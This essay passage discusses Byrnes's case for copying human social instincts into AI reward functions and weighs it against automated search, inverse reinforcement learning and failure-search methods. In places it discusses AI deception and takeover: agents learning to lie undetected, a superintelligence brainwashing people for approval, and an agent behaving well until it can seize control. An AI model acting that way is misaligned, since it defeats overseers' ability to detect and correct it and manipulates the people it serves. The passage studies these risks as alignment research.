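This was a forecast about what engineers would do. Byrnes defended it at length in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, but said there that he had no idea which approach would make a safe AGI easier to build. He later came to think that hand-written drives were much more promising for safety as well. The forecast and the safety case need separate tests, because engineers might avoid evolutionary search because of its cost without copying anything from the hypothalamus.

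### The comparison with flight

The 2021 essay compares AGI with other machines inspired by animals. People who wanted to build a machine with flapping wings studied how animals fly, learned some aerodynamics, built something and improved it by trial and error. They didn't simulate generations of creatures and reward the best fliers. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, and early robot builders from the way people and animals move. Chemists who work on artificial photosynthesis use automated search, but only for narrow questions, such as which molecule to put at one spot in a design people have already worked out.

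Engineers do sometimes design a whole component by evolutionary search. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites that carried an antenna whose odd, bent-wire shape was found this way. The search was practical because a computer could quickly predict how well each candidate antenna would work. The Wright brothers also had a quick test, a wind tunnel they built in 1901 and used to compare the lift of up to 200 small model wings. No one has a comparable test for kindness. An engineer who copies a social drive has to decide, without any simple measurement, which features of the brain circuit are essential, like the curve of a wing, and which are incidental, like feathers. The lack of a measurement is an even bigger problem for a search, which has to score every candidate.

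Byrnes used the comparison to predict how engineers would develop the learning algorithm. In the scenario he considered likely, they would mostly ignore the rest of the brain, including the circuitry that calculates reward, and insert their own reward function, starting with whatever was easy and obvious. So the history of engineering is a reason to expect that people will write an AGI's reward function, but not that they will consult neuroscience to write it. He wants them to consult neuroscience because he thinks the easy and obvious choices would produce a ruthless machine.

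### Which programs suit automated design

Byrnes also argued in 2021 that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm directly. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, makes a related objection to forecasts based on evolution. Developers don't train AI with an outer loop that starts each learner from nothing and runs it for billions of learning steps before making the next change. Pope estimates that human culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if culture retains only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns.

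Developers often use automated design for other programs. For example, a learning algorithm finds the rules an image classifier uses to tell a truck from a bus. Byrnes argues that developers shouldn't use the same method to find the learning algorithm itself. He thinks automated design works best for programs that take little computation to run, so that the search can run them millions of times, and that are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, because it can label thousands of pictures a second and has to capture the shape and coloring of trucks and everything else. A learning algorithm may run for weeks on a supercomputer, and it rests on a few principles simple enough for people to write, such as that something seen once will probably turn up again.

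A social reward function doesn't fall clearly on either side. It runs quickly, since a computer could evaluate Byrnes's formula for compassion in well under a microsecond. But to score it, a search has to train agents with it until they mature and see how they turn out. Image classifiers are easy to search for because a program can run one on a picture and immediately check the answer against a label. The first condition should therefore cover the time and compute needed to score a program as well as to run it.

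Whether the second condition holds depends on the part of the reward function. The formula *r* = *a* × *f* × *p* is short enough for anybody to write. Its input signals are harder to write by hand, because telling a face from a cloud or a groan from a laugh is about as complicated as telling a truck from a bus. Byrnes thinks engineers could train detectors for them with ordinary machine learning.

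| Program | Cheap to run? | Cheap to score? | Too complicated to write by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detector for faces or voices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brain-like learning algorithm | No | No | Probably not |
| Rule that turns signals into social reward | Yes | No | Unknown |

The size of the genome sets a rough upper limit on how complicated the rule in the last row can be. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits per letter, and only about a tenth of it appears to be under selection. Those 75 megabytes have to specify every organ as well as the whole Steering Subsystem, so social drives can account for only a small part of them. Even that small part could hold a rule too long for anyone to want to write out. A programmer could write the rule in an afternoon if Byrnes's circuit is roughly right, but writing it by hand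 becomes much less attractive if human sympathy consists of a thousand special cases.

In the 2021 essay, Byrnes also argues that if a search discovered the learning algorithm and the reward function together, tangled up in one large network, the resulting system would be slow. He expects it to run many orders of magnitude more slowly than one that people designed. The network might have evolved its own method of planning, but it would carry out each step through a great many multiplications. Neither the programmers nor the software that normally speeds up code could identify what it was computing and substitute something faster. This is a good argument against searching for both together, but it hardly applies to a search for the reward function alone, because the reward function would use a tiny share of an AGI's computation.

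### Learning rules that a search discovered

Byrnes wrote in 2021 that, as far as he knew, no search for a new learning algorithm had produced state-of-the-art results. This is no longer true. In October 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiscoRL, a machine-discovered reinforcement learning rule, in *Nature*. Each of their agents chose an action and made several predictions, some of which had no meaning assigned in advance. A second network, the meta-network, took as input what the agent had done and what reward followed, and computed how the agent's choices and predictions should change. The search used meta-gradients to adjust the meta-network so that the agents it trained would score higher.

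The rule discovered through a search on 57 Atari games beat every published human-designed rule on those games, including MuZero's. It also did well on games the search had never used. The search took less than three days on about a thousand processor cores.

Byrnes could point out that people still designed the agents' networks, the meta-network and the types of prediction that agents could make. He has made similar replies before. By his count, a 2019 search for better language networks supplied only 385 bits of information, far less than the human-written code around it. But DiscoRL's search trained the network that acts as the learning rule, rather than just picking a few settings, and nobody wrote that network's contents. In a March 2026 revision of his argument, Byrnes still says that projects relying heavily on outer-loop search are not overrepresented among the most impressive results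 in machine learning. A single success doesn't refute that, but it does show that learning algorithms are better suited to automated design than his two conditions suggest.

DiscoRL is weaker evidence about social drives. Its agents received the game score as their reward, and the search used the same score to judge the learning rule. The search changed how the agents learned from reward, not the reward itself. It could also improve the rule after short stretches of play, without waiting for an agent to finish learning. A similar search for compassion would need a way to score how compassionate an agent is.

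AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches over programs instead of networks. A language model proposes changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known method of its kind, which dated from 1969. It also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centers that recovers about 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity. A language model can use what it has learned about programming to suggest sensible changes, so the search needs far fewer trials than it would with random mutation. Language models have improved a great deal since AlphaEvolve was announced.

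All of these tasks had a test that a computer could run quickly and that was hard to cheat. For example, a computer can check whether a proposed way to multiply matrices gives the right answer. If engineers found a test of similar quality for social drives, Byrnes's argument from cost and precedent would be much weaker. Without one, a better search might just find better ways to score well without producing the intended drives.

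### Readable reward functions and unreadable minds

Byrnes's first safety argument for reverse-engineering is that people would understand more of the resulting AGI. Even in his preferred design, engineers would have trouble understanding the AGI's huge learned model of the world and its learned sense of which thoughts are promising. But people would write the reward function, so they would control exactly how it works and could monitor it while the AGI runs. If a search had built everything from scratch, he thinks engineers would be lucky even to find the part of the network that models the world.

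This advantage doesn't extend to the goals the machine learns. The four numbers that performed best in the grid world of food and water are easy to read, but predicting how an agent will behave under them takes more thought. The compassion formula is just as short, but Byrnes has written two long essays working out its effects on people. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he admits that he finds the effects of Approval Reward hard to reason about, and the combined effects of approval and sympathy even harder.

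A search can also produce readable code. AutoML-Zero, a Google project that evolved learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations, produced 16 lines of code by Byrnes's count, and its creators had no trouble understanding them. Google's engineers preferred AlphaEvolve's data-center rule to one based on a neural network partly because they could read and debug it. A search that worked this way could return a social reward function with sensible variable names and comments. The comments could still be wrong; for example, a line labeled "reward for relieving hunger" might reward something else after a lifetime of learning.

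A circuit isn't readable just because it comes from a brain. The reader who wrote to Byrnes in 2020 also pointed out that evolution didn't design brains to be interpretable, and Byrnes answered that the inventors of artificial neural networks hadn't aimed for that either. If engineers transcribed the hypothalamus synapse by synapse without working out what it computes, their code would be as opaque as an evolved network. A half-finished effort at reverse-engineering might therefore produce code that is no easier to understand than the results of search.

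### Agents that evolve in their own society

Evolution designed our reward function and we aren't so bad, so some people hope that artificial agents that need to cooperate might evolve altruism too. Byrnes suspects that this intuition motivates projects such as DeepMind's Melting Pot, a collection of multi-player games that tests how artificial agents treat each other.

One of his objections is that social life doesn't reliably produce gentle animals. Humans, bonobos, chimpanzees and wolves are all intensely social, but chimpanzees and wolves are much quicker to attack when provoked. Like Soares, he thinks the result depends on details of group life that would be hard to control in a simulation.

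Byrnes also objects that agents that evolve to cooperate in a virtual world will have friendly instincts toward one another, whereas people want AGIs to be friendly to humans. Humans are often compassionate toward their friends but much less often toward an enemy tribe, animals on factory farms or spiders, and an evolved AGI might put humans in one of those categories. Mutual benefit wouldn't be enough to prevent this. As Byrnes remarked in another exchange, brewers and yeast have helped each other flourish for a very long time without any need for kindness on either side.

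Written drives have a clear advantage here. Programmers could connect a hand-written drive to detectors trained on human faces and speech, and choose whose approval the drive rewards. They might also be able to connect an evolved drive to information about people if its inputs were separate from the rest of it. In the apple games, for instance, each agent's reward network received the other players' recent points as plain numbers, and a programmer could feed it numbers about people instead. But nobody has tested whether a drive that evolved among agents in a game would still do anything good after that change.

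Byrnes next raises the objection his reader made in 2020, that evolution gave humans jealousy, spite and bloodlust along with compassion, and a simulation might do the same. *The Selfish Machine* argues that people can select for traits such as docility, and designers could likewise mark down any agent that behaved spitefully. But hostility can support cooperation. In Harvest, for instance, the evolved reward networks may have had to react against greedy players. Designers who selected for successful groups could therefore end up selecting for a taste for punishment too.

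In February 2026 Byrnes added an argument that applies to any search. A search can only find designs in the space it covers, and every reward function in that space might lead to a callous AGI. For example, if the reward depends only on what outside observers can detect, it can only punish lies that somebody discovers, so a capable agent learns to lie more skillfully. Changing the size of the punishment doesn't help. Byrnes thinks a good reward function has to respond to the agent's thoughts, as he believes the human one does through its Thought Assessors. If so, somebody has to understand that much about the design before a search can succeed. However, programmers who wrote the same kind of reward function by hand would fail in the same way, so the argument is not specific to evolution.

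### Removing spite and keeping compassion

If engineers understood the human drives, they could try to copy only the good ones. In the earlier example, a hostile boss's misery brought a reward of 0.4 because *f*, the value for friend or enemy, was negative. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers keeping *f* always positive. If a programmer set its minimum to 0.1, the same misery would bring a reward of −0.08, and the AGI would feel slightly sorry for the boss. If the minimum were zero, the AGI would be indifferent.

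Byrnes thinks an AGI without spite could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. He is more concerned that an AGI that had never felt spite might be unable to recognize it in a person, because in his model people detect others' feelings by briefly re-creating them. He suggests that AGIs might need a very low level of spite, or need it only during training. Another possibility is to let an AGI learn about human emotions from videos, then find the resulting concepts inside its network and label them by hand. That would no longer copy the brain's method, and it would depend on tools for reading neural networks that may not be good enough.

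Neuroscientists would have to determine how far drives can be separated. Byrnes suspects that the friendly and hostile reactions involve different groups of cells in the hypothalamus, although his formula combines them. He thinks sympathy and the wish for approval come from the same cells in different situations. An engineer might therefore find it easier to remove spite than to remove status-seeking without also losing sympathy. Parenting and aggression circuits also overlap in mice, which is another reason to be cautious about assuming that drives can be separated.

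In his 2020 reply, Byrnes wrote that the whole approach would be less promising if sympathy can't exist without jealousy and self-interest, or if social instincts depend inextricably on having a human body and living among humans. The approach would be more promising if engineers could build an AGI that can't switch off its sympathy the way people do when they dehumanize someone. Byrnes has since proposed how some of these drives work, but nobody has built them into an agent and tried removing one.

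Making drives easy to edit also makes it easier to change them for the worse. Byrnes expects that in a world with many AGIs, competition would favor replacing generous ones with selfish ones. If a clearly labeled number set the strength of compassion, a company could quickly lower it. A company with an evolved reward network could retrain it to reduce compassion, but would have more trouble knowing what else it had changed.

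### Too late, or only in part

Reverse-engineering may take too long. Byrnes said in 2020 that scientists might not understand social instincts by the time AGI arrived, which would be bad because it would close off an option. Six years later he has a detailed hypothesis but has identified few of the cells it involves. Engineers don't need the Steering Subsystem to build a capable machine, so research on learning algorithms could finish first.

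*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a scenario in which a group of researchers has built a powerful brain-like AGI that lies and cheats, and asks Byrnes what reward function to write. Other groups will probably be able to build one within months, or a year or two at most. That would leave no time to start mapping the hypothalamus, so Byrnes would have to base his advice on what neuroscientists had already learned.

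In this scenario Byrnes also assumes that training a brain-like AGI takes very little computation, so researchers can quickly try one version after another. This assumption weakens his earlier case against search, which relied on each simulated lifetime taking weeks or months. If a lifetime took an hour, researchers could test thousands of reward functions in the time one good mouse experiment takes. But many of those tests would create a capable agent with untested and possibly hostile motives, and researchers would need a way to contain them all. Searching with weak learners would be safer, but the best drive found might not work in a strong learner.

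Byrnes concedes that even if the neuroscience starts early, it will probably recover only the most important fifth or so of the circuitry. The missing parts may be the ones that keep the others in check, as his own theory illustrates. Compassion is probably the first drive that most people would want to copy, but Byrnes thinks that an AGI with Sympathy Reward alone would try to fill the world with as much pleasure as possible, perhaps by strapping everyone to a table and giving them heroin. In people, Approval Reward opposes this, so an engineer who understood only Sympathy Reward, even perfectly, could build something terrible.

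Byrnes doesn't plan to copy all the other social instincts either. He believes there are separate circuits for play, loneliness, love, lust and the wish to be feared, and he sees basically no use for any of them in making an AGI safe. He may be right, but he is guessing which parts of human nature keep people decent, and nobody has observed a mind with only the parts he would keep.

A partial copy also makes it harder to argue that the machine is safe. Engineers couldn't just point to how people behave, so they would have to explain in detail how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions. Byrnes says that would take a textbook that nobody has written. He also wouldn't rely on greater intelligence to make an AGI kinder. The mathematician Emmy Noether seems to have been both brilliant and good, but William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, later campaigned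 for eugenics.

These objections apply at least as strongly to an evolved AGI. Its drives would come from a history that no human shared, so people would be an even poorer guide to its behavior. Its one advantage is that its drives would have worked together in the simulation that produced them, whereas a set of drives that engineers picked out of a human brain might never have worked together on their own.

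### Human instincts in a very powerful agent

Even a perfect copy of human social instincts would have problems. These instincts evolved among individuals of roughly similar strength, who could punish or abandon anyone who behaved badly. A commenter on Byrnes's work cited the saying that power corrupts as a sign that human social behavior isn't very stable when someone's abilities grow.

Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time, and his 2026 notes present it as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist begins by noting that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would discover, so it might never picture getting caught. If it craved admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so they could adore it more.

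The optimist answers that approval also leads to pride, which doesn't need an audience. People care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, without trying to brainwash either into approving. Byrnes also noticed that he dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet happily disagrees with people in public when he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he cares more about seeing himself as honest than about avoiding other people's anger. The optimist also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in this account, stayed fairly sane and humble.

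This evidence is thin. Most of it is one unusually scrupulous person's introspection, and Lee is a debatable example of virtue that survives power, since his government detained political opponents without trial. Byrnes concludes only that some motives can withstand extreme differences in power, and that they develop only under certain conditions.

Byrnes thinks those conditions concern where pride comes from. Someone may become a proud wine expert because the people they admire love wine, or because they love it themselves and so come to admire others who do. Byrnes prefers the second path for an AGI. A machine that learned its virtues from the people it wanted to please might learn to seem honest, since seeming honest wins approval. One with an innate dislike of confusion might instead come to take pride in finding the truth and telling people about it. Byrnes currently favors building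 such a machine and having it advise people on how to deal with more dangerous AIs. He admits that this is closer to copying one aspect of his own temperament than to copying the average human.

He also admits that he hates this plan and expects it to fail, and prefers it only because the others he can think of seem worse. He says it would be surprising if the human design were the best one available. He values studying it because it suggests mechanisms he would never have thought of otherwise, such as pride that grows out of a dislike of confusion. He hopes researchers will find a general way to describe innate drives, so that they can write down the human ones and then look for others that work better.

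## What search could add to a reverse-engineered design

Byrnes expects people to write the reward function, but he thinks they may well use an outer-loop search to set numbers that nobody can work out in advance, including the relative strengths of innate drives. Neuroscience could leave many of these numbers unknown. For example, neuroscientists might establish that people enjoy a friend's happiness and also want the friend's good opinion, without learning how strong each drive should be in a machine.

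### Tuning the strengths of five drives

Suppose engineers have written code for five drives, two of them non-social (food and novelty) and three social (company, sympathy and approval). The reward at each moment is

*r* = food + *w*₁ × novelty + *w*₂ × company + *w*₃ × sympathy + *w*₄ × approval

Food needs no weight of its own because only the ratios matter. An agent whose five drives were all twice as strong would have the same preferences. If each of the other four weights can take five values, there are 5⁴, or 625, possible settings. Choosing one takes only 9.3 bits of information, so people would still have done nearly all the design work.

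To evaluate one setting, the program creates a world with ten newborn agents that share the same four weights and lets them learn until they mature. It then puts them in test situations, such as meeting a hungry neighbor or one who refuses help, and records what they do. It repeats this in 20 random worlds and averages the results.

Instead of trying all 625 settings, the program could start with ten random ones and fit a smooth surface to their scores. The surface would give a predicted score for each untested setting and an estimate of how uncertain that prediction is. The program would then test ten more settings whose predicted scores are either high or very uncertain, and update the surface. After ten rounds, it would have tested 100 settings in 20,000 lifetimes, compared with five million lifetimes in the earlier example of a search for a whole reward function. Even with brain-scale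 learners, ten rounds of 140 days each would take just under four years.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Sympathy weight | Approval weight | Hungry neighbors fed | Neighbors fed against their will |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 85% | 4% |

If the score is the first percentage minus twice the second, the last setting wins with 77 points. The table is more useful to a designer than the winning weights alone. In this example, sympathy makes agents help and approval stops them from forcing help on others, as Byrnes's theory predicts. If approval had made no difference to forced feeding, that would have counted against the theory, or at least against the engineers' code for it.

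The search would also show how sensitive the score is to the exact weights. If all the settings near the winner score almost as well, engineers don't need to know the weights precisely. If the score drops sharply when one weight changes by a tenth, the design is fragile, and the best weights for a small learner probably won't suit a large one. Engineers could repeat the search with learners of several sizes to see whether the best ratios between weights shift. If no setting does well, the fault probably lies in the written drives, the worlds or the learner, and more tuning won't help.

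Nobody seems to have run a search like this on drives copied from the brain. The closest precedent is the apple games, where selection tuned fourteen numbers in a social reward, but that reward wasn't modeled on any known circuit.

### Fitting what a wiring map leaves out

Search could also help earlier, while researchers are still working out what a circuit computes, by estimating values that a connectome leaves out. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) estimated these values by training a model with a real circuit's wiring to do that circuit's job.

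Their model covers the parts of the fruit fly's visual system that detect motion. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type share their properties, which leaves 734 unknown numbers. These set each type's response speed and resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. Without the wiring map, there would have been more than a million unknowns. The researchers showed the model clips from an animated film and used gradient descent to adjust the 734 numbers until the model could estimate how everything in the scene was moving.

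They did this 50 times and compared the ten best models with measurements of real neurons from 26 earlier studies, none of which they had used in training. Together, the ten models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and they identified the fly's known motion detectors. Both the wiring and the task were necessary. Models with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers predicted responses to light and dark well, but were poor at predicting which direction of motion a neuron prefers.

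The method would suit the hypothalamus if somebody mapped its wiring, but later work on flies has found that a good fit can be misleading. Liu (2026) points out in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that two groups among the 50 models had nearly identical task errors, 5.297 and 5.316, although one type of motion detector preferred opposite directions in the two groups. A similar ambiguity in a social circuit could be disastrous, because two fitted models of the circuit for friend and enemy might do equally well on their training task while one of them treated a friend's distress as rewarding.

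In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested the same 50 models on an illusion. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern that brightens gradually and then darkens abruptly, over and over. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 models would signal motion in the direction that flies turn. Only three did so for each orientation of the pattern, and none did for both.

Wiring maps also contain errors. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, compared nine wiring maps of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. The maps came from four flies, and some showed the same fly but differed in proofreading or synapse-detection software. These differences could be as large as those between individual flies, and could make a model fail when the researchers moved it from one map to another.

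Some conclusions about a circuit hold up even when some of its properties are unmeasured. Liu modeled the part of the fly brain that learns about odors, where 307 dopamine neurons signal reward and 16 signal punishment, and tried 200 settings of its unmeasured properties. Keeping the two signals separate, as the real wiring does, improved learning in 88 percent of the settings that let the model learn well, and mixing them never helped. But another apparent advantage of the real wiring reversed when Liu allowed only settings that agreed with physiological data. Engineers who fit a social circuit should therefore trust only what stays the same across many fits. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed in 2025 that recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can also rule out wrong fits.

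No one can yet apply the full method to social drives in a mammal, because the wiring map doesn't exist. A related method has worked on courtship in flies. In 2024 Benjamin Cowley and colleagues reported silencing more than a dozen types of visual neuron in male flies, one type at a time, and recording how the males' behavior toward females changed. They trained a network to predict the behavior, switching off the corresponding unit whenever the data came from a fly with silenced neurons. The fitted network suggested that combinations of cell types guide courtship, including some involved in non-social behavior. The network describes how a male turns what he sees into actions, but not what he finds rewarding.

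### Inferring rewards from recorded behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain an animal's behavior. A researcher lists features that might matter, such as the distance to food or to a companion, and a program looks for weights that make the animal's recorded choices score higher than the alternatives.

*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied this use of search to animals that forage together. Social behavior is harder to explain than solitary behavior because an animal may approach food because it wants the food or because it expects another animal to go there. The method therefore estimates the long-term reward each animal can expect from each action, averaged over what the others are likely to do. It needs only recordings and no simulator of the animals' world. The inferred rewards differed between leaders and followers, both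 for places and for their position relative to each other. *Unveiling the latent dynamics in social cognition with multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning* applied a similar approach to people in a cooperative task.

Many reward functions can explain the same behavior. For example, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim only that the rewards they find are compatible with what the animals did, not that they are the true ones.

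The two candidate formulas for a mouse's need for company, which base reward on the need *n* itself or on changes in it, show how stubborn this problem can be. Let *γ* be the factor by which a reward counts for less with each step of delay, and add up all future rewards under each formula. Most of the terms in the second sum cancel, which leaves

total under the second formula = *n*₀ + (1 − *γ*) × total under the first

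where *n*₀ is the need at the start. Since *n*₀ is the same whatever the mouse does next, both formulas rank its possible plans in the same order. If company were its only drive and it planned perfectly, no amount of watching could tell them apart. They do differ in strength. With *γ* at 0.99, the second formula is only a hundredth as strong, so it would more easily lose out to hunger or, in an AGI, to whatever else its designers reward.

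Researchers can narrow the possibilities with evidence from inside the brain. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) inferred rewards from the movements of freely exploring mice and compared those rewards with recordings of the mice's dopamine. Their method treats the reward for an action as a probability distribution because dopamine signals vary widely from trial to trial.

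Another approach is to watch the same individuals in different conditions. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) models agents that weigh their own welfare against that of others. Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit to provide another with 3, but won't do so to provide 1.5. If it cares only about those payoffs, it must value the other's welfare between 1/3 and 2/3 as much as its own. In practice an observer doesn't know the agent's own payoffs, so a gift of food might come from altruism or from not wanting the food. Villin and Dimitrakakis found that they could reliably separate the two by placing agents in different groups, and could then generate behavior with any chosen degree of altruism. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related mathematical result. If researchers observe an agent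 in environments where its actions have sufficiently different effects, the inferred reward will predict its behavior in new environments, even if other rewards also fit the observations.

Another difficulty is that these methods estimate what an adult animal values, including learned tastes, while engineers building a social-instinct AGI need the innate reward function that led to those tastes. Inverse reinforcement learning is therefore more promising as a check on reverse-engineering than as a replacement for it. If neuroscientists write down a formula for a mouse's drive for company, they can test it by checking whether agents that grow up with that formula make the same choices as mice.

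### Reward code written by language models

Programmers can also use a language model to propose changes to the reward function itself. The best-known example is Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues released in 2023. They gave GPT-4 a description of a task for a simulated robot and the source code of its environment, and asked for 16 reward functions. A simulator trained the robot with each one. The program then gave GPT-4 the best of them, with a record of how each term of the reward had changed during training, and asked for improved versions. After five rounds on each of 29 tasks, Eureka's reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83 percent of the tasks. Some of the best had little in common with the experts' versions.

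Eureka scored each robot with a formula, such as how far it had run. REvolve, which Rishi Hazra and colleagues presented in 2025, dealt with tasks where good performance is hard to define. People watched pairs of videos, such as clips of a simulated car driving, and chose the better performance. Their choices determined which reward functions the language model combined and modified next.

Neither project involved social drives, but the method could extend to them fairly directly. A current language model could start from Byrnes's compassion formula and write variants, such as one in which *f* is never negative or one in which an agent can't reduce its distress by looking away.

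The main problem, which the apple games shared, is that a simulator contains facts that innate circuitry would have to infer. A language model given the code for a world of social agents would probably write a reward that increases as the variable for a neighbor's hunger decreases. Engineers would have to restrict the model to signals like those the Steering Subsystem receives, including the outputs of Thought Assessors, which would make the task much harder.

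### What the Aintelope project produced

Before engineers tune or rewrite a set of instincts, they might want to check whether it produces anything like the expected behavior. In 2022, three people from Hamburg's effective altruism community started a project called aintelope in response to Byrnes's call for research on human social instincts. They collected more than 60 candidate instincts and built a toy world for reinforcement learners. They hoped to show that a few instincts could make simulated agents behave as if they valued things like altruism or honesty. Volunteers did all the work until September 2023, when the Foresight Institute began funding two of them. A status report from early 2024 mentions work on agents with several instincts but gives no measurements.

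The project's main published result is a set of nine small test environments, which two of its members, Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), present in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*. Each environment is a 5-by-5 grid. In one, an agent has to keep its food level within bounds, so it can fail by eating too much or too little. In another, two agents share a single food tile that only one can use at a time, and a crude, hand-written version of sympathy gives each agent points whenever the other eats.

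The researchers trained standard reinforcement learners for a million steps in each environment and repeated this 100 times. These were the average scores per step in a revised version from July 2025:

| Agent | Keeping food within bounds | Sharing food |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −90.8 | −87.5 |
| Best trained learner | −90.7 | −81.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini (one trial) | −92.8 | 11.4 |
| Hand-written rules | 8.2 | 41.5 |

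The trained learners did little or no better than chance, even though they were rewarded for the other agent's meals. This is weak evidence against such a reward, because the learners also failed when they were alone and only had to stop eating. They were probably not capable enough for the test, although some did very well in a simpler environment where more food was always better. The experiment also didn't compare agents with and without a social instinct, which the original plan required.

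The follow-up paper *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on similar balancing tasks and reported systematic failures that resembled the behavior of a runaway optimizer. The founder's profile on the funding site Manifund still describes the project's aim as reverse-engineering the motivations of people and multi-agent systems. But the project has published no test of its list of instincts, so its original experiment remains a proposal.

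### When good scores mislead

Any search that judges reward functions by the resulting conduct can misjudge them, and the simplest cause is luck. Suppose that all 100 settings in the five-drive example are equally good, and that scores vary from world to world with a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaged over 20 worlds, each setting's score will have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The best of the 100 scores will typically be about 2.5 standard errors too high, so the winner will look 5.6 points better than it is. Engineers can correct for this by testing the winner in new worlds.

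Testing in new worlds of the same kind won't reveal that the score measures the wrong thing. If the score in the five-drive example had counted only the neighbors fed, the setting with strong sympathy and weak approval would have won with 90 points, and nobody would have noticed the force-feeding. Pihlakas and Pyykkö found a real example in an environment where food grows back only if agents don't eat it too quickly. The agent that moved at random scored highest. That agent took so long to find any food that the food had spread over the whole map. Someone who saw only the score might have thought the agent was holding back to let the food regrow.

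A setting can also look prosocial because of some feature that all the test worlds share, such as an audience or a balance of power. Designers can add worlds without these features, but the search will then find settings that do well in those worlds too, perhaps for some other accidental reason. So the designers need to keep some tests out of the search and use them only on the final candidates. If a candidate fails and the designers go back to tuning, those tests have become part of the search, and the designers need new ones.

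### Searching for failures

Instead of looking for the best weights in a fixed set of worlds, a program can hold the weights fixed and look for the world in which the agents behave worst. If *H* measures the harm that agents with reward function *R* do in a world *e*, the search looks for

worst *e* = arg max *H*(*R*, *e*)

If a failure occurs in one world out of 10,000, a thousand random tests would have a 90 percent chance of missing it. A search can do much better if near misses give some warning. For example, if agents become slightly rougher with their neighbors as food gets scarcer, the search can keep making food scarcer to look for the failure.

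Dhawan's experiments on the fly models show that a search can find failures that random testing misses. The program looked for the smallest change to a film of moving stripes that would make a model report motion in the wrong direction. For ten of the models, changes of about a quarter of the stripes' contrast were enough, except at full contrast, where no change the program could make worked. Random noise as strong as the successful changes never reversed the reported direction in 660 attempts on the fly models and ordinary image-processing networks.

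Developers already search for failures in language models. Anthropic has released Bloom, a tool in which one model invents scenarios meant to bring out a chosen kind of misbehavior and another scores the resulting conversations. A similar program could invent worlds for agents with social drives. Byrnes's theory lists ways people escape the pain of sympathy, and the program could start with those. It could look for worlds in which agents avoid the sick, come to treat a suffering group as enemies, or keep a neighbor happy with drugs. It could also automate the test Byrnes suggested, in which the balance of power shifts.

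No one appears to have done this with a proposed set of human-like drives. Pihlakas and Pyykkö plan an environment that tests whether an agent will take a better reward at another's expense, but that would be one fixed test rather than a search. In their preliminary runs, some learners did well 95 percent of the time and failed badly in the other 5 percent, so looking at averages isn't enough.

If a search finds a world where the agent causes harm, engineers who wrote the drives themselves can trace which drive caused it, change the code and search again. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. An agent might behave well until the moment it could seize control, leaving no near misses to guide the search. The search also can't test situations the simulator can't represent, such as an AGI inventing a technology nobody has thought of.
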